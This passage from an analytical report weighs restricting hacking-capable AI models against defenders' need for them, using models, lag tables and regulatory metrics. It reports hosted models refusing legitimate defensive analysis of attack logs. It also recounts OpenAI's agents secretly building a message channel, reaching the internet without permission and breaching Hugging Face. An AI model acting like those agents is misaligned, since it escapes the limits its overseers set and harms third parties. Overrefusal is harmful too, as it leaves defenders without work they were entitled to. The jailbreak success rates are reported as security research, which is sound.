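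Refusals can do the most damage during an attack. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company wanted AI models to help it analyse more than 17,000 of the attackers' recorded actions (Commey, 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). It first tried commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack commands. It finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model running on its own computers. Hugging Face recommended that defenders keep a vetted model of their own ready for work that hosted models reject. It didn't name the companies whose models had refused, and nobody has measured how often such refusals happen.

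### Why is access so easy to credit to a rule?

Fable 5's customers lost access within about a day of the Commerce Department's letter, and the letter was clearly the cause. But the harm from hacking changes over months, and it depends on how many criminals are active, what they attack and how well their victims have prepared. If ransomware attacks on hospitals fell after a new access rule, the cause could be the rule, better backups or a few arrests.

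Access is also the first step towards harm, so a fall in access can overstate the fall in harm. In the earlier invented example, restricting access to the more capable model cuts attempts from 200 a year to 40 and expected harm from $30 million to $6 million. Suppose that half of the 160 people shut out then turn to another model, and that 8% of their attempts succeed. This adds $9.6 million of expected harm, bringing the total to $15.6 million. Access to the more capable model has still fallen by 80%, but expected harm has fallen by only 48%. If all 160 people switched models, it would fall by just 16%.

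The example also leaves out the defenders. If the restriction keeps the hospital's security staff from using the model, they may miss a flaw they would otherwise have patched. Attackers who have switched to another model could then exploit that flaw, so the restriction could increase total harm.

### When does a restriction favour attackers?

The result depends on each group's substitution time, which is how long someone denied access to one model needs to get another that is good enough for the same purpose. The substitute could be a rival's model, a stolen copy or access bought through a middleman. Commey has modeled this mathematically, but the work is a single-author preprint and its inputs are illustrative assumptions, so its logic is more useful than its numbers.

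Commey assumes that an actor without a substitute has the same chance of finding one in the next week, however long they have been looking, so a single yearly rate describes each group. Sophisticated attackers have a rate of 0.95, so they wait 1/0.95 years on average, or nearly 13 months. Defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 17 months on average. The chance that an actor with rate r has found a substitute after t years is 1 − exp(−rt). After one year of restriction, that is 61% for the attackers and 50% for the defenders.

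The restriction has therefore made the attackers more likely than the defenders to have such a model. If the developer had released the model to everyone at the start, both groups would have had it, which would have raised the attackers' chance by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50.

Commey also proves a more general result that covers the whole time each group has access, with less weight on later years. Under restriction, a group keeps r/(r + ρ) of the value of immediate access, where r is the rate at which it finds substitutes and ρ is the yearly discount rate. That fraction rises with r, so the restriction favours attackers whenever they find substitutes faster than defenders do. At Commey's discount rate of 0.35, attackers keep 73% of the value and defenders keep 67%.

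With other rates, the restriction works as intended. If attackers have a rate of 0.2 and defenders a rate of 1.5, release adds 82 percentage points for attackers after one year and only 22 for defenders. Both cases are plausible. A state hacking group may steal a model that a small hospital cannot replace, while a large bank could well find a substitute before a minor criminal gang does.

A restriction can be worthwhile even if it favours sophisticated attackers, because many other attackers are opportunists who would misuse a powerful model on a public website but wouldn't go to much trouble to find one. They have few substitutes, so a restriction keeps nearly all of the capability from them. Commey also considers a state that already has an equally good model. Restricting another model doesn't weaken that state and may deprive defenders of a tool. The restriction then makes sense only if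 the benefits of stopping opportunists and avoiding an irreversible release outweigh the help defenders lose.

### Will the chosen defenders be ready in time?

Anthropic set up Glasswing to give selected defenders a head start. They get one only if they have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the developer releases the model to everyone. Commey derives the chance of this from three quantities:

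- m is the yearly rate at which the chosen defenders finish deploying their protection.
- s is the yearly rate at which attackers find a substitute.
- T is the length of the window in years.

The chance that the defenders finish during a very short period dt at time t is m × exp(−mt) dt. The chance that the attackers have found nothing by then is exp(−st). If the two are independent, we can multiply them and add up the results over the whole window:

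P = ∫₀ᵀ m × exp(−(m+s)t) dt = m/(m+s) × (1 − exp(−(m+s)T))

The fraction m/(m+s) is the chance that the defenders would finish first if the window never closed. The bracketed term is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes. Commey's baseline has s = 0.95 and m = 2.5, which means the defenders take just under five months on average.

| Deployment rate, m | Window | Chance that defenders are ready in time |
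|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 4 months | 50% |
| 2.5 | 8 months | 65% |
| 2.5 | Unlimited | 72% |
| 5 | 4 months | 72% |

Doubling the four-month window raises the chance that defenders finish deployment in time from 50% to 65%. Doubling the speed of deployment instead raises it to 72%, the same as keeping the window open forever at the original speed. With the four-month window, there is a 19% chance that attackers find a substitute first and a 32% chance that neither side has finished when the window closes. A longer window can help only in the second case.

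How long a restriction lasts can therefore be a very poor guide to how much protection it gives. In Commey's example, slow defenders with a rate of 0.5 face attackers with a rate of 4. A year of exclusive access gives the defenders only an 11% chance of being ready, and an unlimited period wouldn't raise that chance much.

In some ways, the formula overstates the benefit of restricting access. It leaves out the risk that a chosen defender might leak the model. If leaks raised the attackers' rate from 0.95 to 2, the chance of success in the four-month case would fall from 50% to 43%. The formula also describes a single typical deployment. If the chosen defenders look after only a fifth of the exposed systems, a 50% chance of being ready means that about 10% of all exposed systems are protected in time, on average. Finally, the formula counts a patch as protection even if it doesn't work.

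Commey suggests tying public release to results, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, rather than to a fixed date. This would reward the work that makes the period of restricted access useful. But the rule would probably also need a final date, or slow defenders could delay the release indefinitely while attackers found substitutes.

### How much does the ranking depend on the inputs?

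The rest of Commey's model compares four policies: controlled access, early access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It scores each by its benefits to society minus its harms. Under the baseline assumptions, early access for defenders scores highest, open weights with safeguards is a close second, and controlled access is third. The best length for the early-access period is 1.72 years, but the model caps this period at two years, and Commey warns against reading the figure as a recommendation.

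Commey then varied 13 inputs and calculated the best policy for 2,048 combinations. Open weights with safeguards came first in 43.6% of them, early access in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on which combinations Commey chose to try, so they aren't probabilities that each policy is right. Controlled access came first in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used narrower ranges for the inputs, and in 32.3% when the ranges were wider.

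The inputs that affect the ranking are also hard to measure. Controlled access ranked first in 2.5% of cases when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it was in the highest. It also did much worse when the general benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, were given a higher value. Assumptions about those benefits affected the ranking at least as much as assumptions about how quickly attackers could find substitutes. Someone who already favours open release or tight control could therefore choose plausible inputs that support their preference.

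According to Commey, a regulator would need figures that nobody has collected to use the model for a decision, including the time each group takes to find a substitute, the time from getting a model to installing working protection, and the harm done by people whom only a public release would help. The gap in test scores between open-weight and closed models is a poor proxy for the time needed to find a substitute, because a hospital may lack the staff or hardware to run an open-weight model on the day it appears.

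Companies can't give a neutral ranking either. Commey points out that controlled access protects a developer's revenue whether or not it improves security. Fortune reports that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so it has a commercial reason to offer its best tools selectively. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how AI companies help decide which defenders have the strongest tools. Open release can also benefit a company, since it may win users and undercut a competitor while other people are harmed by misuse. A developer's preference for either policy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good for the public.

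### Are strict controls worth their cost?

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that governments should be very reluctant to restrict which models companies can release. They say a measure needs stronger justification the more "extraordinary" it is, meaning the more it acts on harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

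The June order had all three. Officials acted before anyone had shown that the jailbreak had caused harm, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and officials sent the letter without a public process. Paubox quotes Christopher Padilla, a former US official in charge of export controls, who thought the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Anthropic believes the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The objection is much weaker against Glasswing, because Anthropic was limiting its own product.

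Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could enforce strict controls for long. Controls on nuclear weapons have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, since the core techniques are widely known and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight releases, then ordinary access to hosted models, and perhaps eventually what researchers can publish. Kapoor and Narayanan want supporters of strict controls to say in advance where they would stop.

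Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society more resilient, so that it can withstand and recover from attacks whichever model the attacker used. Their main example is software that finds flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years, are free for anyone to use, and have become an important part of cyber defence. This encouraging example may not carry over to recent models, because the older tools mostly found flaws, while AISI's tests show recent models carrying out long attacks by themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI could temporarily upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals and power grids would be at real risk.

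The best argument for restricting access is that resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree. They think restrictions might help in the short run, and testing models before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They also admit that resilience needs laws, funding and cooperation between agencies, which the US government has struggled to deliver. A ban is quicker because the executive can impose it alone. But if the ban provides only a few months, hospitals will be no safer afterward unless somebody has used that time to help them find and patch their flaws.

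This makes it reasonable to accept a temporary restriction and still object to a permanent one. If we put Commey's baseline rates and a four-month window into the formula, doubling the speed of deployment helps the chosen defenders as much as removing the time limit, and it doesn't require the government to keep everyone else out indefinitely. Faster deployment costs money, which a restriction can appear to save because the cost falls on the people who lose access. A regulator who wants to restrict a model should say who will use the extra time, which systems they will protect and what would end the restriction early. If the regulator can't answer, we can expect the rule mainly to change how many people have access.

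## How long does it take from a new capability to working defences?

A temporary restriction helps only if somebody finishes a defence before attackers catch up. In several cases in 2026, developers took a few weeks to strengthen the safeguards on a model that was good at hacking. The makers of open-weight models took roughly four to seven months to match the best closed models. It's much less clear how long hospitals, companies and software maintainers need, partly because people measure the time from different start and end dates.

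### When does the clock start and stop?

Take a developer whose new model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software. The dates below are invented.

| Event | Date | Why it's hard to date |
|---|---|---|
| The developer first detects the ability | 1 January | Only the developer knows, and it may test late |
| The developer releases the model | 1 March | Some partners may have had it earlier |
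| The developer's safeguards start working | 15 March | Someone may find a new jailbreak afterwards |
| A capable open-weight model appears | 1 August | "Capable" depends on the test and the pass mark |
| Attackers have that model working | 1 September | Attackers don't announce it |
| Hospitals have their defences in place | 1 December | Some hospitals finish late or never |

The developer's delay is the time from detection to working safeguards, which is two and a half months in this example. The adaptation buffer is the time from the first public sign of the capability until it becomes widely available, which is five months. The exposure window is the time when attackers can use the capability and the defences aren't ready. This happens twice in the example, first in the first half of March, when anyone can misuse the hosted model, and again for three months from September.

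A developer can shorten its own delay without affecting the later dates. If this developer had finished its safeguards before the release, the hospitals would have been safer in March, but their exposure in September would have been the same.

For the later period, let a be the number of months from release until attackers can use the capability, and d the number until the defences are in place. The exposure window is d − a, or zero if the defences come first. Here a is 6 and d is 9, so the window is 3 months. Delaying attackers by a month shortens the window as much as patching a month sooner, although the burden falls on different people.

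The stopping date is harder to choose, because hospitals don't all patch on the same day. Suppose attackers arrive six months after the release, and that of 1,000 hospitals, 600 patch within three months, 300 take nine months and 100 never patch. The typical hospital then has no exposure window, but 300 have a window of three months and 100 have one that never closes. Measuring only until the software company publishes its patch would miss these differences.

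### Can a restriction keep a capability scarce?

If a government could keep a dangerous capability away from attackers indefinitely, the speed of defences would matter much less. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states should try to do this by treating AI that could help terrorists somewhat as they treat nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments would track advanced chips and stop smugglers from supplying rogue actors. Developers would protect their models' parameters from theft, and would detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders for known pathogens.

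States that secured uranium could limit who built a bomb, and Hendrycks and colleagues think AI chips have similar strategic importance. They also think rival powers share an interest in keeping such capabilities from terrorists, which makes cooperation more plausible than it would be for a general limit on AI.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner agrees that advanced AI could make massive attacks much easier, that some people would attempt them, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she thinks a restriction with no end date would fail, and that enforcing it would threaten people's freedom.

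Her main reason is that any fixed level of capability gets cheaper to reproduce. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3, which took an estimated $4.6 million or more of computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. If costs kept falling at that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later. A company's sales claim is weak evidence for an exact rate, but better chips and training methods clearly lower the cost.

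Toner therefore separates two kinds of target. A frontier target covers the most advanced systems at any given time. Only a few organisations can build these, because they need huge numbers of chips, so governments have some chance of keeping track of them. A fixed-capability target covers a particular skill, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The number of people who can get a model with that skill keeps growing. Misuse is mostly a fixed-capability problem, because the existence of a better model does not make the grid any safer.

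She asks readers to imagine that each year a nuclear bomb needed less uranium, at a lower level of enrichment. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants, but eventually they'd have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective. With AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

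Defenders might stay ahead by using the newest model against attackers who have an older one. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) give some support for this in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They find that falling costs let more people reach a given level of performance, but also let the biggest investors reach a higher one, so those investors may stay ahead. Toner agrees that using the newest model can help defenders in some cases, but she treats it as one part of adapting because it doesn't help a hospital that has no access to that model or no staff to act on its findings.

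Toner also criticises advocates of open models who stop once they've shown that restrictions won't work, because the danger remains. She proposes lengthening the adaptation buffer and using it. Developers can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting dangerous skills earlier, for example through trials of how much a model helps novices. A writer in Lawfare goes further and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

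Toner doesn't claim that her approach is certain to work. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Power and water companies may be unable to overhaul their security in time. She limits her argument to misuse by people and is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI system that escaped human control. She supports some of the same tools that Hendrycks and colleagues support, but for different purposes. For example, export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations train frontier models.

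The cost argument seems right, and it makes an indefinite restriction a poor way to protect against hacking. That argument is less reassuring when a defence takes longer to build than any buffer is likely to last. The case made by Hendrycks and colleagues is strongest then, because a long delay would be very valuable, but the delay would be no easier to enforce.

### What does adapting involve?

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. Retraining a model to refuse requests or limiting who can use it therefore doesn't count. They compare adaptation to building sea walls to limit the damage from climate change, as opposed to cutting the emissions that cause it.

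Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation into three kinds, which roughly match the deterrent, preventative and corrective controls of ordinary security. Avoidance makes an attack less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage. They mention backup power for hospitals as an example of remedy. Similarly, a hospital that can restore its records within a day is exposed to harm for less time, even if it patches slowly.

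To adapt, society must identify the risk, choose a response, and carry it out while measuring whether it works, then start again. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. Carrying out the response can take far longer than the other steps. People understood the dangers of smoking for decades before governments took effective measures, because acting also required money, staff and agreement between institutions.

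Defenders can begin some of the work before the danger arrives. DARPA and ARPA-H, two US research agencies, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to get better at finding software flaws. If defenders start early enough, d can be shorter than a even when the work takes years.

### How long is the buffer for hacking?

Researchers usually estimate the buffer from the release lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, made a similar comparison. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every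 six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate by the research firm Lyptus.

| Measured by | Skill | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI | Separate hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
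| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models at the time | 6–7 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Open models in general | Closed models in general | 5.7 months |

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, so the buffer seemed to be shrinking. Barry's later figure makes that less certain, although the two figures come from different tests. AISI is also less confident in its result for network attacks than in its result for separate tasks, because it has far fewer simulated networks. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't tune its setup to get their best performance.

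A lag of several months can mean a large difference in ability. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long. The lag describes past progress, and AISI warns that it doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

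Developers can also train a model for a particular skill. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Z.ai held back the parameters for two weeks while it tested its safeguards with selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then released the parameters under a licence that lets almost anyone use them.

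Those two weeks seem to have produced little protection. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly interfered with its tests of earlier open-weight models.

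Fasano and colleagues say that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Barry's estimate is a reason for some caution, because six or seven months before GLM-5.3's August release was January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both claims can be true if GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself but does so less reliably than Mythos Preview.

### Why isn't the release lag the attacker's waiting time?

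Some attackers don't need to wait for an open-weight release, because they can jailbreak a hosted model, steal an account or use a hosted model with poor safeguards. They can also make a model they already have more capable by connecting it to other software. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* describes tests by the US contractor Booz Allen, in which Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th out of 18 models. When the testers connected it to software that supplies hacking tools and keeps the model on task, it rivalled Mythos, which had scored 67 points higher.

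Giving a model more computing power has a similar effect. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3-Codex had about a 50% success rate on 3.1-hour tasks with two million tokens, and on 10.5-hour tasks with ten million. A model that failed a test in April may therefore pass it in June with a larger token budget, even without a new release.

Other attackers will take longer than the release lag, because they lack the hardware or skill to run a large model or have no way into a network. Some will not be interested, because an easier method already works. For example, a criminal who can buy a hospital employee's password has little reason to spend a month configuring GLM-5.3. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) cites Verizon's figures for 2025, in which attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 20% of breaches and by abusing passwords or other credentials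 in 22%.

The release lag is still useful for planning because it's public and roughly measurable, but defenders should expect the most capable attackers to arrive earlier and many others later.

### How quickly do defenders fix what the models find?

The best evidence comes from Firefox. Pesoli and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks. Mozilla, Firefox's developer, later credited Mythos Preview with finding 271 bugs fixed in version 150, and rated 180 of them high severity. In April 2026 alone, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources. A well-prepared software company can evidently fix hundreds of flaws within weeks, much less time than a four-month buffer allows.

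Mozilla is close to a best case, though. It already had systems for testing code automatically, removing duplicate reports, and checking and releasing patches. Many open-source projects depend on a few maintainers with little money. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but that figure doesn't show how many had been fixed or how many users had installed the fixes.

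Pesoli and colleagues argue that repair has become the bottleneck because AI makes finding possible flaws cheap. Somebody still has to check each report, prepare a fix, review it and release it. They write the cost of each accepted fix as:

C_accepted = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

The four costs are for generating reports, validating them, preparing fixes, and reviewing and releasing those fixes. N_c is the number of reports, and π_s is the share that describe real security flaws.

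In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 reports, of which 300 are genuine. Each report takes 2 hours to check, and each genuine flaw takes another 6 hours to fix and 4 to review and release the fix. The total is 5,000 hours, which would take ten people working 30 hours a week about 17 weeks. If a better model doubles the number of reports and everything else stays the same, the team needs about 33 weeks, longer than any of the lags in the table.

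Halving the number of false reports in the original batch would save the team only a little over two weeks, because most of the work goes into genuine flaws. AI could save much more time if it wrote good patches and tests as well as finding flaws. The team could also repair the most dangerous flaws first, though this helps less if two-thirds of the flaws are high severity, as with the Mythos bugs in Firefox.

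A finished patch doesn't protect a hospital until the hospital installs it. Browsers often update themselves, but a hospital may have to test a patch on medical equipment first or may own a machine that its maker no longer supports. Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC now advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days" and to take old systems offline if they can't scan, patch or monitor them properly. A hospital with three IT staff may find these targets impossible to meet.

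### Why are biological defences slower?

A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but no one can update people's immune systems that way. Researchers have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The first Covid-19 vaccines were authorised about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast, and much of the world waited longer for a dose. Even those eleven months are longer than the four to seven months that open-weight models take to catch up on hacking.

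Toner's quicker suggestions are stockpiling protective equipment, expanding disease monitoring, and screening orders for DNA and other key materials. She also suggests developing treatments that work against many pathogens, such as a universal flu vaccine. These treatments might take years, but governments can start before they know which pathogen an attacker would choose. Toner offers all these measures as illustrations and says she isn't a biosecurity expert.

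It's harder to tell when a new capability has arrived in biology than in cybersecurity. Tests on a simulated network show within days whether a model can complete a cyberattack, but a laboratory trial with novices takes months, and developers have released better models by the time the results appear. Toner thought the buffer for known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Steph Guerra describes open-weight models that are about as capable as frontier models in biology, which suggests that much of the buffer may already have passed.

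A developer's safeguards therefore have to last longer in biology than in hacking. The hypothetical developer in the safety case promises to correct a failure within one month. That limits how long its own model stays dangerous, but it doesn't give a government the years it may need to build up vaccine production.

### Who could complete one attack, and when?

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to take over the network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

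*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished the attack in 1 of 10 runs. It is the first open-weight model known to have done so. Moonshot planned to release the parameters by 27 July, and TechInformed confirms that it later released them.

| Date | Who had a model that could finish | Restrictions on attackers | State of the defences |
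|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown, before 7 April 2026 | Anthropic's staff | Internal use only | Security updates, access controls and logging already exist |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations with Mythos Preview | Vetted partners only | Partners look for flaws, and Mozilla fixes 423 Firefox bugs during April |
| Between April and 23 July, exact days unknown | Customers of other closed models, including GPT-5.5 | The developers' safeguards | Partners have found over 10,000 flaws by June, number fixed unknown |
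| 16 July | Users of the hosted Kimi K3 | Safeguards that didn't stop the testers' attacks | Number of protected networks unknown |
| Around 27 July, exact day unknown | Anyone able to run Kimi K3 | None that Moonshot can reliably enforce | Number of protected networks unknown |
| Unknown | Anyone able to run a capable open-weight model | None that developers can reliably enforce | Most small networks have the basic protections |

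The hosted release of Kimi K3 came 100 days after Anthropic's announcement. If Moonshot kept to its plan, it released the parameters 11 days later. The adaptation buffer for this attack was therefore between three and four months, slightly shorter than AISI's estimate of the general lag. Anthropic had longer, but it's hard to say how much longer because, according to Epoch AI, an earlier version of Mythos Preview was noticeably weaker at hacking than the April version.

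The result also depends on the pass mark. If the capability means finishing in at least 3 of 10 runs, as Mythos Preview did in April, Kimi K3 didn't have it in July and the buffer was longer. Ten runs are too few to be sure, since a model that finishes one of them could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But Kimi K3's average of 17 steps was well below the 28.5 that the most capable US models had reached by then. On a separate test with 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the most capable models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

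An attacker may not need a reliable model, because ten independent attempts with a 10% success rate would give a 65% chance of at least one success. AISI estimated that a full-length run with GLM-5.2 cost $46, so ten would cost $460. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network the failed attempts might alert someone.

The 10,000 flaws that Anthropic's partners found probably have little to do with this attack. AISI built the network with weaknesses for a model to find, and it recommends ordinary protections that existed long before Mythos Preview, including regular updates and strict access controls. Peter Haigh of the NCSC likewise acknowledged in December that his advice wasn't new and that only the urgency had changed. For small, weakly defended networks, the exposure window had opened by the second half of July at the latest, and it closes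 for each organisation when that organisation puts the recommended protections in place.

By then the leading models had advanced further. In AISI's tests, two OpenAI models took over Zero Energy, a harder network that already had many of the protections that The Last Ones lacks. AISI published that result on 1 December, but OpenAI had begun releasing one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September. If open-weight models again need four to seven months from that release to catch up, they could match it between early January and early April 2027. Defenders who first heard of the capability from AISI would have between one and four months to prepare.

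## Which quantity should a regulator track, and how could each mislead?

A regulator can track capability scores, residual risk, access or the exposure window to find out whether a rule is working. Residual risk is closest to the harm that most rules are meant to prevent, but it depends on estimates that nobody can check quickly. The other three are easier to observe in some ways, but each can improve while people become less safe.

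### How do the four compare?

The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Quantity | Closeness to harm | Response to the rule | Measurability today | Resistance to gaming | Speed of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | Low | Low | High | Medium | Days for hacking, months for laboratory trials |
| Residual risk | High | High for hosted models | Low | Low | Weeks for safeguard tests, years for actual harm |
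| Access | Low | High | High for approved users, low for intruders | Low | Days |
| Exposure window | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Months |

Residual risk is a direct estimate of harm. The exposure window is a less direct measure, since a hospital can go through a 60-day window unharmed if nobody attacks it. Capability scores and user numbers describe only conditions that make harm possible. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that when companies use capability as a stand-in for risk, a particular safeguard becomes harder to justify, because nothing ties the score to a specific way people could get hurt.

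A rule can change access within a day, as the June order on Fable 5 did. Better safeguards can lower the residual risk from a hosted model within weeks, but they do little for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Rules affect the exposure window less reliably because it also depends on rivals' releases and on how fast hospitals install patches. Rules hardly affect capability scores, since most don't require developers to lower them.

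Capability scores are the easiest of the four quantities to measure well. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) says that capability tests are relatively simple to run and avoid the uncertainty of estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. But the tests can miss the dangers of a "jagged" model, which is weak at some tasks and unexpectedly strong at others. Access is harder to measure because developers can count approved users but not people who have stolen an account. The exposure window is also harder to measure because nobody keeps a full record of when hospitals finish their defences, although the release dates of open-weight models are public. Measuring residual risk requires both tests and expert guesses about attackers.

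Feedback is slowest for rare, severe attacks, because it could take decades to learn whether an estimate was right. Caputo and colleagues expect earlier warnings from hacking. Attackers will probably exploit easy flaws in weak systems before they manage serious attacks on well-defended ones, and many organisations already report such incidents. In biology, there are fewer small harms to learn from. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) makes nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen. A regulator could check its assumptions in the same way, but only after an attack.

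Capability scores and the exposure window get medium ratings for resistance to gaming because outsiders can check part of each, by rerunning a test or looking up a release date. Residual risk and access depend more on assumptions and definitions that the company chooses.

### How can the figures improve when nobody is safer?

A developer can report a low capability score or a low residual risk by testing badly. The helpful-only model looks weaker than it is if staff don't try hard to find its dangerous skills, and the safeguards look stronger than they are if the red team gives up early. Both errors lower the estimated uplift.

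Weak testing tends to show up later, for example when outsiders get a much higher score by giving the model more tokens or better tools, or when users find a jailbreak within days of release that the red team missed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites research suggesting that testers who see only a model's outputs find less of the risk. It adds that the EU's Code of Practice requires a safety margin for testing errors, but company policies often omit this margin. If a regulator's limit were 0.10 extra successful attacks a year and the margin were half of that, a developer would have to show an estimate of 0.05 or less.

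A developer can lower its marginal risk figure without changing its model by switching to a looser baseline, such as a rival's model instead of a world without AI. The regulator can catch this by also asking for total risk, or by having the developer recalculate last year's figure with the new baseline. If last year's figure falls too, the new baseline accounts for at least part of the improvement.

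Tight access can look like success even when defenders lack the tools they need. The warning signs are long waits for approval, frequent refusals of legitimate work, and known flaws that stay unpatched because the people responsible can't use the best tools. Another is Hugging Face's switch to an open-weight model after hosted models refused to help. A rule that rewards wide access for defenders can also mislead, because a developer can approve thousands of people who never use the model.

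A company can also make its response time look shorter by counting from a later date. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how much the choice of date could matter. OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had turned an internal software server into a message board and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

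| Event that starts the clock | Date | Days until OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 12 May | 68 |
| An agent reaches the internet without permission | 26 May | 54 |
| A monitoring tool alerts staff, who decide not to stop the test | 27 June | 22 |
| OpenAI opens a security incident after the server fails | 5 July | 14 |
| A new alert starts the investigation that uncovers the attack | 19 July | 0 |

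OpenAI published most of these dates and admitted that some early signals could have led to a faster response. A less open company could have reported only the last alert and claimed that it acted the same day. A regulator would need the company's logs and internal messages to catch that.

### What would a two-year record show?

The following invented record covers one developer's hosted model and one kind of severe cyberattack on hospitals, just before a rule takes effect and two years later. Uplift is the number of extra successful attacks per year compared with a world without the model.

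| Figure | Before the rule | Two years later | Conclusion from this figure alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a capability test | 35% | 80% | The danger has grown and the rule has failed |
| Uplift without safeguards | 0.26 | 0.60 | The model could help attackers more than twice as much |
| Uplift with safeguards | 0.066 | 0.070 | The rule has kept risk almost steady |
| Vetted defenders | 50 | 5,000 | Defenders are much better equipped |
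| Developer's delay | 40 days | 10 days | The developer protects its model four times as fast |
| Exposure window | 0 days | 60 days | Hospitals are less safe |

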